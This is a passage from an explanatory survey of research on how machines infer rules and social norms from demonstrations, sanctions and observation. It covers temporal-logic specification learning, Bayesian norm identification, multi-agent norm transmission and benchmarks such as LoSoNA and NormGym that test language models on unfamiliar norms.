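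The program generated the demonstrator's rule during the search but never returned it. The formula "always eventually clean" was shorter, at three symbols instead of five, and fitted slightly better under both kinds of scoring. Every run returned "always eventually clean" and the still shorter "always clean". A few runs also returned other formulas, such as "at every step, the robot has just vacuumed or the room is clean at the next step".

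"Always clean" did well even though the room was never clean in any demonstration. Under state-based scoring, its advantage can only come from the random continuation. The demonstrations end with little dirt and a charged battery, and random actions do better from that state than from the start. The true rule fits imperfectly because the demonstrator had to recharge and so often broke it, with six of its ten actions being something other than vacuuming.

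Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas are arguably better descriptions than the rule they had programmed in, because they lead to the same behaviour. They also concede that IRL could easily recover a suitable reward in both environments, probably faster. Their method's speed was a serious weakness. In CleaningWorld, an action-based run took about nine hours on average, and a state-based run more than five. The number of formulas grows exponentially with length, so a norm as long as the care robot's would take much longer to find.

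Other researchers worked on faster methods. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues also looked for the most probable rule behind behaviour in an environment that involves chance. They used the principle of maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond what the data show. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia found a compact encoding that cut the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode. By 2021, Vazquez-Chanlatte's method in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* could search the enormous space of finite automata for probable rules, though it still used only a few propositions that the designers had defined.

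### Several rules for one behaviour

The program had already found the vacuum cleaner's rule but ranked another above it, so a faster search would not have helped. "Always clean" and "vacuum until clean" call for the same actions in the demonstrated room, so the demonstrations do not favour either rule. The two rules can call for different actions in other settings. If the robot moved to a house where someone spilled paint, "vacuum until clean" would have it run the vacuum cleaner over the paint, while "always clean" would let it look for a better method. If a child offered to sweep, only "vacuum until clean" would require the robot to do the work itself.

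E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that, for certain classes of rules, no learner can be sure of eventually identifying the right one from positive examples alone. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that these classes include linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas over finite sequences. If the learner's current guess is too permissive, every acceptable example will fit it, so no amount of acceptable behaviour will expose the mistake. A learner that guesses strictly to avoid this will forbid things that the demonstrator merely hasn't done yet.

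Roy and colleagues' learner takes a maximum formula size and looks for a formula that accepts all the examples and is as tight as possible, meaning that no other formula within the size limit accepts all the examples and allows strictly less. Without the size limit, the tightest formula would permit only the recorded examples. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, this one needs no random baseline and so no model of the environment, which makes it much easier to apply. However, if a robot never floats off the floor, a random baseline shows that floating was never possible, whereas a search for the tightest formula may well return one that requires staying on the floor as part of the task. Several formulas can also meet this definition of tightness while allowing different behaviour, and the learner returns only one of them.

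### Bayesian inference and the dinner table

A learner can keep several candidate rules instead of settling on one. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) give every candidate formula a prior probability and then revise it using the demonstrations. The learner can use the resulting distribution over rules to decide how confident to be when it judges new behaviour.

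Considering only formulas with three kinds of clause keeps the problem manageable. The clauses can require that a condition always holds, such as staying clear of an obstacle, that certain subtasks are eventually completed, or that some subtasks come before others. The prior gives each possible clause a probability of belonging to the rule. For the ordering clauses, one can choose among several priors that favour different structures, such as separate chains of subtasks or branching trees.

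The revision depends on how likely a demonstration is to satisfy a formula by chance. A formula with N clauses allows 2^N combinations of true and false clauses. If all combinations were equally likely, a demonstration would satisfy every clause by chance only once in 2^N times. A demonstration that satisfies a formula with more clauses is therefore stronger evidence for it, and each extra clause satisfied doubles the odds. A demonstration that breaks the formula counts heavily against it. Kasenberg and Scheutz's random baseline serves the same purpose, since both methods favour rules that behaviour would rarely satisfy by chance. But treating all combinations as equally likely is much cruder than simulating the environment.

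In simulations, the method worked well with few examples. When an agent had to visit three of five places in a fixed order and the other two at any time, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. Shah and colleagues then recorded six people setting a dinner table, 71 times in all. The participants were told to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, put out whatever pieces the meal required, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the prior that favours separate chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the prior that favours trees, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon.

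Nobody had asked people to do this, but they did it in all but four of the 71 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues classify such clauses as "extra" rather than incorrect, because a robot that obeys them still sets the table properly. That is reasonable for a robot that only sets tables, but one that also judges how others set them will find fault with people who have done nothing wrong. The example also suggests that more data may not help, because whether the false rule appeared depended on the choice of prior, not the number of demonstrations.

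### Unreliable records and whole policies

These methods assume the record of events is accurate, although sensors fail and observers miss things. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded sequence with the set of all sequences that differ from it in at most a given number of details. The learned formula must fit at least one sequence in most of these sets. They tested this on a simulated building where the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. The learner received examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, with errors added.

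In three of four tests, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This omits the temperature and the delay, and it reverses the direction of the rule. A controller that never switched on the air conditioning would satisfy the returned rule while leaving the occupants too hot, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Fahim and colleagues reasonably say that their formulas are closer to the truth than those of an earlier method, which returned formulas such as "hot at the next step", but that is a weak recommendation.

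Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, return to the difficulty that SlimChance illustrated. Their learner compares whole policies, good and bad, instead of individual histories, and its rules set thresholds on probability. In one example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office with probability at least 0.9, and must avoid a decoration on the way with probability at least 0.9. In SlimChance, the rule "eventually good with probability at least 0.9" separates someone who always tries, and so eventually reaches the good state with probability 1, from someone who never tries and reaches it with probability 0. The drawback is that the learner needs examples of bad policies and a full model of how each agent behaves in every state. It could have these for software agents that can be inspected, but is unlikely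 to have them for the members of a household.

### Asking about the difference

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested in 2017 that a learner might pose new situations to the demonstrator instead of only watching. Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops a related idea to address the identification problem directly. Its learner lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples so far. It then picks two, constructs a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks a teacher whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula.

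In the main example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the learner's best guess requires only that a delivery follow each pickup eventually. The learner tests this guess by querying the teacher about a robot that picks up twice and then delivers once. The teacher rejects this behaviour, which refutes the guess. The teacher never has to read a formula, which is an important advantage if the teacher is an ordinary household member.

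Roy and Huang tried this on 36 rules, 16 of them in simulated environments such as a taxi that carries a passenger. When the learner compared its guess with every remaining candidate, it identified all 36 rules in every run. It started with ten labelled sequences, then needed an average of 6.2 queries when any sequence was allowed and 2.5 when queries were limited to sequences possible in the environment. With rules of seven symbols, the learner sorted through millions of formulas in about eight seconds, though a single run with a limit of nine symbols took over a minute and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Learning from people will be harder, because the teacher here was a program that never made a mistake and the learner was given the size of the true rule to within one symbol.

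"Identified" also needs a qualification, because different rules can be equivalent in a given environment. In the taxi environment, the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" allow the same behaviour. No question about that environment can distinguish the two rules, and Roy and Huang count either as correct. The difference matters only if the rule is applied elsewhere. In a city where passengers sometimes walk to their destination, a passenger who arrives on foot could satisfy the first rule but not the second.

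They also checked how often ordinary observation would reveal a wrong rule. A quicker version of the learner, which compared its guess with only three rival rules at a time, ended with a wrong rule in 135 runs in the environments. Testing these rules on 60 random sequences of behaviour exposed three of them, and 300 sequences exposed 21. The undetected rules disagreed with the true one on at most 0.2% of random behaviour. A learner that only watches could therefore observe a household for a very long time before its mistake mattered, and the mistake might then matter a great deal, because rare situations are often the ones people have rules for.

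### Language models as a source of candidate rules

Since around 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write temporal formulas. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) treats translation from ordinary language and learning from examples as separate routes to a specification, but some recent systems combine them. Roy and Huang let the teacher add hints such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which a language model could turn into a formula. They did not test this translation, but their results suggest that it would need to be accurate. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%, but when the learner used incorrect hints to narrow its search, its success rate fell from 100% to between 54% and 74%.

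*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to propose rules from a video. The model first lists the events in order, using a fixed vocabulary. It then uses that list to write formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can refer to measured quantities and time limits. The model is not allowed to set numbers, such as how near counts as "near" or how long a step may take. These come from recordings of a robot that has already done the task successfully. A final filter removes formulas that too many other successful recordings violate.

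The division of labour is sensible, because a video of a human hand gives little information about how close a robot's gripper should get. The filter is less convincing, because it checks only that successful behaviour satisfies a formula. A formula that is always true would pass, and the filter removed none of the seven formulas for the cube-pushing task. Still, the formulas were useful for training. Across four manipulation tasks, robots trained on them reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of attempts, compared with 81.5% for robots trained on rewards people wrote for each task.

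The exception was a task in which the robot had to stand a peg upright. The benchmark counts this as success even if the robot is still holding the peg. In the video, the demonstrator let go, so the model's formula required the robot to release the peg and leave it still. Robots trained on this stricter rule got the peg upright at some point in 59% of attempts, compared with 98% for the hand-written reward, and had it upright at the end in only 5%. One cause was a badly fitted threshold that allowed a lean of 15.9 degrees, although the peg topples at 11.8. But the video alone doesn't show whether letting go was part of the task or just what the demonstrator did afterwards, and the vision-language model had to pick one interpretation.

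## Inferring the norms a group shares

One person's behaviour usually fits several rules, and it cannot show whether a rule belongs to the community or only to that person. Watching other people helps with both problems, especially the second. Suppose a newcomer to a village sees someone walk past a tree of ripe apples without taking one. That person may dislike apples or may have just had lunch. But if five people on different errands all walk past, and each could have had a free apple, it is unlikely that all five had private reasons. A norm against picking the apples would explain everyone's behaviour.

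### Updating a belief about a norm

Bayesian inference puts numbers on this argument. After each observation, the learner revises the odds that the norm exists:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm).

Suppose the learner's prior belief in the norm is 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, and that someone near the tree passes up an apple with probability 0.9 if the norm holds and 0.3 if it does not. Each person who passes up an apple then triples the odds. After three people the odds are 27 to 19 and the belief is about 0.59. After five they are 243 to 19 and the belief is about 0.93. Taking an apple has probability 0.1 with the norm and 0.7 without it, so if a sixth person takes one and nobody punishes him, the odds fall by a factor of seven and the belief drops to about 0.65, which is still well above the prior.

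Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the observations are independent, given whether the norm holds. Suppose the probability of passing up an apple is 0.3 because three people in ten dislike apples and never take them. Without a norm, five strangers would all walk past with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, but one person would walk past five times with probability 0.3 because her dislike of apples persists. Even if the norm made her certain to walk past, watching her five times would raise the belief that the norm exists only from 0.05 to about 0.15. Observing a group helps mainly because different people's choices are more independent than one person's repeated choices.

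Strangers may also act alike for reasons other than a shared norm. The apples may be sour, or each person may be copying the one in front. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment, not about norms, in which people could see one another's choices but not the private information behind them. They learned faster than people who couldn't see others' choices, but being in a larger group helped only when they could see the private information too. A hundred people who all follow the first three provide much less evidence of a norm than a hundred who decide independently.

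Researchers apply the same reasoning to real crowds. *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group* (2025), a study of the space that pedestrians leave around groups, assumes that an action is socially unacceptable if people rarely take it even when it would be their best option. It attributes the few violations to honest mistakes or to reasons the observer cannot see.

### Evidence from sanctions and from detours

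Early methods for software agents relied mainly on one kind of evidence. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2009) used sanctions. In their simulated park, agents walk around, eat, and sometimes drop litter. Some agents object to litter and yell or shake their heads at whoever drops it. An observer that sees such a sanction looks back over the offender's last few actions and calculates which actions, or sequences of actions, most often come before a sanction.

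In one example of ten sanctions, every offender had eaten and then littered within the last three actions, but littering was the last action in only five cases. The strongest candidate was therefore "eating and then littering", ahead of littering itself. The observer can correct this by asking a nearby agent whether the candidate is the norm and, if it isn't, asking about part of it. This is a sensible fix, but it requires an agent who knows the norm and answers honestly.

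Omissions are harder to trace. If a waiter shouts at a customer who leaves without tipping, the record before the shout contains no offending action. The learner has to compare that customer with others who weren't shouted at and notice the missing tip.

A method that learns norms only from sanctions cannot learn them in a community where nobody breaks them. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020, first presented in 2013) infers norms from compliant behaviour instead. The learner knows which plans are available to everyone. It observes an agent, infers the agent's goal, and lists the other plans that would have achieved it. It treats a state as possibly prohibited if the state occurs in these alternatives but agents always avoid it, and as possibly obligatory if agents pass through it every time they pursue a certain goal. For example, if travellers from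 Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, there may be a rule against travelling through London.

Travellers may also avoid London because it is expensive, and Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that unequal costs would cause errors in their method. The basic version also assumes full compliance, so it permanently rules out a ban on changing in London once one traveller does so. They proposed an extension that counts the evidence for and against each candidate norm and keeps those whose ratio exceeds a threshold. With few observations, the method also infers too many obligations, because it treats almost anything that two or three travellers have in common as compulsory.

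### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Researchers from both groups collaborated on *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016). Their method computes the odds of each candidate norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms. It updates these odds twice for each observed journey, once for the route and once for any sanctions along the way.

One model of route choice assumes that an agent decides whether to comply, then picks at random from the compliant routes if it does and from all routes if it doesn't. Suppose four routes lead to a destination, three of them through a certain square, and agents comply 99% of the time. An agent takes the remaining route with probability 0.25 if nothing forbids the square, and with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9925 if something does. Seeing it take that route almost quadruples the odds of a ban.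 Avoiding the square is weaker evidence when it means giving up fewer attractive routes. If only one of the four routes used the square, avoiding it would raise the odds by only about a third.

Cranefield and colleagues assume that others notice a violation with probability 0.99 and sanction a noticed violation with probability 0.99. They also allow a 1% chance at each step that someone punishes an agent for reasons unrelated to any norm. Under these assumptions, a sanction right after a suspected violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and silence divides them by about 50. The orchard calculation above counted the taking of the apple but not the silence that followed. Including the silence would have lowered the belief from 0.65 to less than 0.04, whereas an angry shout would have raised it above 0.99. These values are plausible for a strictly policed community, but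 most communities let many violations pass, and a learner using these values there would give up real norms after seeing a few unpunished violations.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on journeys through a random network of 35 locations. The candidate norms required or forbade visits to a location, either always or after passing through another location. They scored the learner on behaviour because different norms can allow the same routes. Precision was the percentage of the learner's own journeys that complied with the true norms. Recall was the percentage of truly compliant journeys that the learner accepted. The table gives precision, then recall, after 20 observations, averaged over 50 repetitions.

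| Chance that an agent disregards the norms | Both kinds of evidence | Sanctions only | Avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The older methods failed because they inferred rules that together prohibited nearly every compliant journey. The Bayesian method kept working even when agents ignored the norms completely. Those agents' routes provide no information about the norms, so the learner must have relied on sanctions alone.

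The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the true norms came from the method's own formal language, as Cranefield and colleagues point out, and the simulated agents chose their routes by the same procedure that the learner assumed. A precision of about 65% also means that the learner would break a norm on roughly one journey in three. In the 1% condition, precision was already 63% after a single observation, and from the next 19 the learner mainly learned which routes it had been avoiding unnecessarily.

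The method also needed a complete list of candidate norms in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) removed this requirement by using a grammar that can generate infinitely many rules. The search starts from a random rule and repeatedly replaces part of it with newly generated material. It tends to keep changes that explain the observations better, and it favours short rules because each extra piece lowers a rule's prior probability. The search found the true norm in a simulated task where a robot arm cleared coloured blocks from a table. The grammar also includes permissions, which act as exceptions to an obligation or prohibition and were missing from Kasenberg and Scheutz's list of formulas.

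### How people combine the evidence

People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) showed 200 Americans two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who is watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy may object. Participants estimated what each character wanted and how likely it was that a norm existed.

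In both stories, participants thought a norm was less likely after the violation and more likely again if the onlooker objected, so they were combining evidence from people in different roles. They also distinguished norms from desires. Even when they knew a character did not want to return the tray, they thought the character was more likely to return it if there was a norm. But they also thought a norm would make people more likely to want to comply.

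Tan and Ong compared these answers with the predictions of several Bayesian models. In the model they favour, norms affect both what people want and what they do. Its predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.94 for trays and 0.93 for litter. It beat the alternatives for litter, but for trays two simpler models did slightly better and a model without norms did equally well. The experiment is good evidence that people raise and lower their belief in a norm as Bayes' rule requires, but weaker evidence about how they think norms work.

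Many participants were also certain from the start that the norm existed, which is unsurprising with littering, so compliance could do little to raise their belief. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the study in a more alien setting, where participants would need to discover a norm instead of adjusting their confidence in one they already know.

### Learning who owns what

A learner that acts will sometimes be corrected. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns from these corrections. They observe that saying "Don't, that's Casey's!" about a mug tells the robot that Casey owns it, that the robot must not pick it up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The robot stores the probability that each person owns each object, and it stores norms as rules such as "do not throw away anything that someone owns".

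When someone forbids an action on an object, the robot looks for a general rule that covers the case without covering many actions it knows to be allowed. When someone permits an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule. People can also state a rule directly. The robot can also use a rule to infer ownership. If it knows that it may not throw away owned objects, and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, it concludes that the cup probably has an owner.

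An unexpected correction may therefore reveal either a new fact about who owns the cup or a new rule. Tan and colleagues would ideally have updated both beliefs together, but they had no principled way to assign prior probabilities to rules, so they used a heuristic. If more than 10% of the instructions so far contradict the learned rules, the robot revises the rules. Otherwise it revises its beliefs about ownership.

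They tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people. The robot was not to throw away any owned block, pick up anything belonging to one particular person, or collect anything red. When it had instructions about every block and knew for certain who owned what, its learned rules correctly identified whether an action was allowed 99.5% of the time. With instructions about a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, they were correct 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. The rules learned from so little information often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones. When told to throw away every block unless a norm forbade it, the robot made an average of 6.3 mistakes across all 20, whereas a robot that learned nothing would have made 15.

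On a real two-armed robot, the system learned from "No Baxter, that's mine!" to leave the speaker's other red objects alone, and it refused when a second person asked it to throw one away. But it complied when the second person claimed to be the owner. Because the system accepts every claim of ownership, it can't protect property from people who lie. It also learns only norms about its own actions and cannot represent borrowing, which depends on time.

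### Learning several norms at once

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) combines these ideas in a Markov game, which is an MDP with several decision-makers, each with its own rewards. The agents live beside a river and earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster near other apples and slower as the river gets dirtier, so everyone eventually has fewer apples to eat if agents pick without restraint and nobody cleans the river. Each agent has some territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

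A norm in this system is an explicit rule. A prohibition specifies actions and a result they must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple on someone else's land. An obligation specifies a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. The time limit lets an observer tell when someone has violated the obligation.

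The learner assumes that all the other agents know the same norms with certainty and follow them while pursuing their own rewards. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that the other agents may also be unsure of the norms. But with this assumption, the learner does not have to infer what each agent believes about them, and it can treat every agent's behaviour as evidence about the same norms.

The learner works out how probable an action would be under a candidate norm by planning from the other agent's point of view. It calculates the value Q of each available action if the norm held, and assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q. Breaking a prohibition lowers an action's value by 1, as much as an apple adds, so other things being equal, a prohibition makes the forbidden action less likely, relative to the alternatives, by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A single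 observation is usually weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates across agents and steps.

There were 68 candidate norms, and any combination of them could be in force, which gives about 3 × 10²⁰ possibilities. Oldenburg and Tan avoided this by updating each norm separately, as if it were the only one. Each started with a probability of 0.05 and counted as learned when it reached 0.95. (The newcomer in the orchard example would need six people to pass the tree to get that far.)

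In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents for 300 steps, and Oldenburg and Tan repeated each condition 13 times. When the experienced agents followed five norms, the learner's final recall was 0.83, meaning that it had learned 83% of the true norms on average. Its precision was only 0.32, so about two-thirds of the norms it had learned were false, or roughly nine false norms alongside four true ones. Watching for longer raised the learner's recall but lowered its precision, which were 0.25 and 0.47 a quarter of the way through.

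The number of false norms the learner inferred seems to have depended little on the number of true ones. With only one norm in force, recall was 0.57 and precision 0.06, which again implies about nine false norms.

Oldenburg and Tan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that trial-and-error methods need. The difference is real, but their learner had a lot of help. It could observe everything everyone did, it had a reasonably accurate model of how the world works, and its list of candidate norms included the true ones.

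### Why the learner was wrong

One of the five norms required farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in it was only 0.4. To pay, a farmer had to chase and catch a cleaner, so farmers often failed, and the learner often concluded that no obligation existed. SlimChance raised the same problem for a single demonstrator, where taking account of what the demonstrator attempted solved it. Oldenburg and Tan likewise conclude that a better learner should distinguish failing to meet an obligation from not having one.

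Other errors came from the environment. For example, the learner inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody had moved under those conditions because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call this an accidentally fulfilled prohibition. People's behaviour is evidence for a prohibition only when they had a chance to break it, so a summer's observations of the orchard are not evidence of a ban on picking apples in the snow.

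The learner also acquired overlapping rules, including duties to clean the river at 30% dirt, 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%. Someone who always cleans at 30% also satisfies the duty to clean at 40%, so both rules gain support. Because the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, it cannot discount the weaker rule once the stricter one explains the behaviour, as a learner that considered them jointly could.

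These mistakes matter to different degrees. An agent that believes in a redundant duty to clean at 40% will behave no differently, although the belief counts as an error in the precision score. An agent that stands still beside a dirty river could do harm, especially if it is the one that should be cleaning. Scoring behaviour instead of rules, as Cranefield and colleagues did, would have separated these cases and might have given considerably higher precision.

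When all five norms were in force, the group's total reward kept rising and most of the orchard survived, whereas without them the fields quickly dried out. The cleaning duties helped most. Bans on picking where apples were sparse had little effect, perhaps because the benefit of saving apples for later was offset by eating fewer now.

### Passing norms on

A community's members change over time, so a norm lasts only if newcomers learn it before the experienced members leave. Oldenburg and Tan simulated six agents, two in each role, with staggered lifespans. When an agent died, a novice with the same role took its place. Three of the first six agents knew the norms at the start. Each run covered three cycles of generations.

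The prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It applied to everyone, so each novice had five others to learn from. The group gradually forgot all its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps, although a novice among permanent experts could learn most of them in 300 steps. Obligations belonged to particular roles, so a novice had only one agent to learn from, and that agent only occasionally needed to perform the duty.

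The way agents handled uncertainty made this worse. Every ten steps, each agent drew a new sample of norms to follow, including each norm with a probability equal to its belief in it. If a duty dropped out of the sample halfway through, the agent abandoned the task. A duty that takes 20 steps has to be included in at least two draws, so an agent with a belief of 0.7 would complete it only about half the time. Its successor would then see little compliance, form a weaker belief, and comply even less. The sampling scheme therefore caused some of the forgetting, and agents that finished the tasks they started might have kept their obligations longer. They would still have had the disadvantage of learning from only one agent.

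In a final experiment, three learners started with no norms. They tried out candidate norms at random, observed one another, and often agreed on a shared set. Some of these norms were useful, such as a duty for egalitarians to clean the river, but others were pointless. In about six of the 13 runs, the agents came to believe that they must not move while facing east.

The assumption that everyone else knows the norms helps explain this. In a group of beginners, the others mistake one agent's experiment for informed compliance. When they copy it, the first agent takes their behaviour as independent confirmation of its guess. Oldenburg and Tan rightly present the result as a way for norms to emerge without punishment, but it also shows that a whole group can believe in a norm without any evidence for it. Their agents had a built-in motive to obey any norm they believed in, so nothing discouraged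 them from keeping a useless one.

### Later work

In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) adapted the approach to keep agents from adopting pointless norms, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. Their agents test a candidate norm in a simulated clinic before believing in it firmly. A revised updating method makes the agents' beliefs change more gradually and keeps them from getting stuck on a wrong answer because of the probability model's complexity. The agents learned the two genuine clinical protocols, which were mixed with 30 decoys, and did not come to believe strongly in any invalid norm. Testing works well here because a clinical protocol is supposed to help patients, and an agent can check whether it does. An agent can test a norm such as queueing on the left only by seeing how people react when someone breaks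 it.

Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their experiments, though they note that sanctions could provide evidence that a norm exists and a motive to follow it. More recent tests include them. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer pursues its own task in a community with one of 50 hidden norms, such as rules about access or sharing resources. Compliant behaviour narrows down the possible norms, while public sanctions, whether against the newcomer or others, show directly which conduct the community rejects. *SCENE* (2026) puts language-model agents in a similar position in group chats, where the reaction to a mistake may be a joke, gossip or no reply.

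## Learning an unfamiliar norm rather than recalling a known one

A newcomer who behaves well in a strange community may have learned its rules by watching or arrived with the right habits. The Bayesian rule learners started with only the information about orchards and litter that their designers gave them, so they had to learn the rules. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about how people behave. If an agent built on one keeps quiet in a library, the rule very likely came from its training, so its silence isn't evidence that it could learn the rules of a place nobody has written about.

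### What familiar etiquette can test

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested the models' knowledge of everyday norms. It used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated the appropriateness of 50 combinations from 0 to 9, and the models predicted the average rating for each combination. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Among models released later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

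The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models estimated the average. Some of the errors were also strange. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72. Still, the models have clearly learned ordinary American etiquette very well.

This knowledge makes familiar etiquette a poor test of learning. Suppose one model recalls that people queue for coffee and another works it out by watching the customers. Both pass by joining the back of the line. Adding demonstrations to the test doesn't help if the model would have passed without them. NormAct, a 2026 test in which agents plan physical tasks around unstated but recognisable norms, has the same limitation. To separate learning from recall, a test needs norms for which prior knowledge gives the wrong answer or no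 answer.

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, studied unfamiliar norms in group chats. In each of their 38 scenarios, the other members follow an unstated local rule, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a bare "yes" or "no", or responding to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. The model then writes the next message. While building the test, they also gave the final message to Gemini 3 Pro Preview without the demonstrations and discarded any scenario in which its reply already followed the rule.

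With an ordinary prompt, Claude Fable 5 followed the local norm in 47.4% of scenarios, and the other seven models did so in fewer than 37%. When the prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern or norm might be relevant, Claude Fable 5's rate rose to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. These two models could evidently infer most of the norms from the chat, but without the hint they often did not infer them or did not act on them. The hint made little difference to GPT-5.5, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did worse with it.

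The screening was imperfect because one model's default style may succeed in a scenario where another's fails. A Gemini model also judged all the replies. Although the rules were local, they were ordinary styles of conversation, so a model could succeed by choosing among styles it already knew.

### Normative competence and silly rules

A research agenda from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to learn a community's rules by detecting social sanctions, attributing them to specific behaviours, and adjusting future actions accordingly. An agent can fail at any step. It may miss a frown, attribute it to the wrong action, or understand it and still not change its behaviour.

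The definition mentions only sanctions, but the agenda's evidence also includes what people do without being punished, what they avoid and what they say when asked. The Bayesian learners used much the same sources, although a language model has no built-in rule for combining them.

Some norms that a newcomer must learn are "silly rules", arbitrary norms that a community still enforces. Dress codes and greeting rituals are common examples. People may punish someone for wearing the wrong thing on his head as seriously as for doing real harm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever the behaviour's other consequences. This explains how silly rules can last, and why the customs a group enforces depend largely on its history.

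A newcomer therefore can't work out a silly rule by asking what would be useful. The hospital agents that tested candidate norms in a simulated clinic would have rejected every silly rule, since none would have helped a patient. This is an advantage for an experimenter, because an arbitrary, newly invented rule is very unlikely to be in the model's training data and can't be inferred from common sense.

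### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* uses 50 such rules in a simple grid world. The main setting is a café with a counter, chairs and three doors. The model controls a newcomer who must reach one place, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. Five to nine other agents go about their own tasks, each wearing one of three colours that mark its social group.

The norms fall into four families. The 12 access norms restrict where anyone may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave through the left door. The 11 procedure norms govern how or when to move, for example only on even-numbered turns. The 16 coordination norms set the shape of the queue, such as a zigzag away from the counter. The 11 allocation norms determine who gets what, such as which exit each colour must use.

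A forbidden move is physically possible, but everyone then sees a red cross on the offender for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task. One of the other agents ignores the norm when planning its routes, which gives the newcomer some violations to observe.

The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step the model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. The last guess then stays fixed while the newcomer goes through three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout, such as a library or a bank. In every test episode the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so an agent that heads straight for its goals will fail.

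An agent could still avoid violations by not moving, so the main score, joint success, counts an episode only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation. One conventional reinforcement learner practised for a million steps under each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, it reached all its goals in the café but achieved joint success in only 6.7% of episodes. With penalties, it reached 10.7% of its goals and achieved joint success in 8.0% of episodes. It had mostly learned to avoid violations and collisions by waiting, which took up more than half its steps.

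The table gives joint success in per cent. The columns for the four families refer to the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
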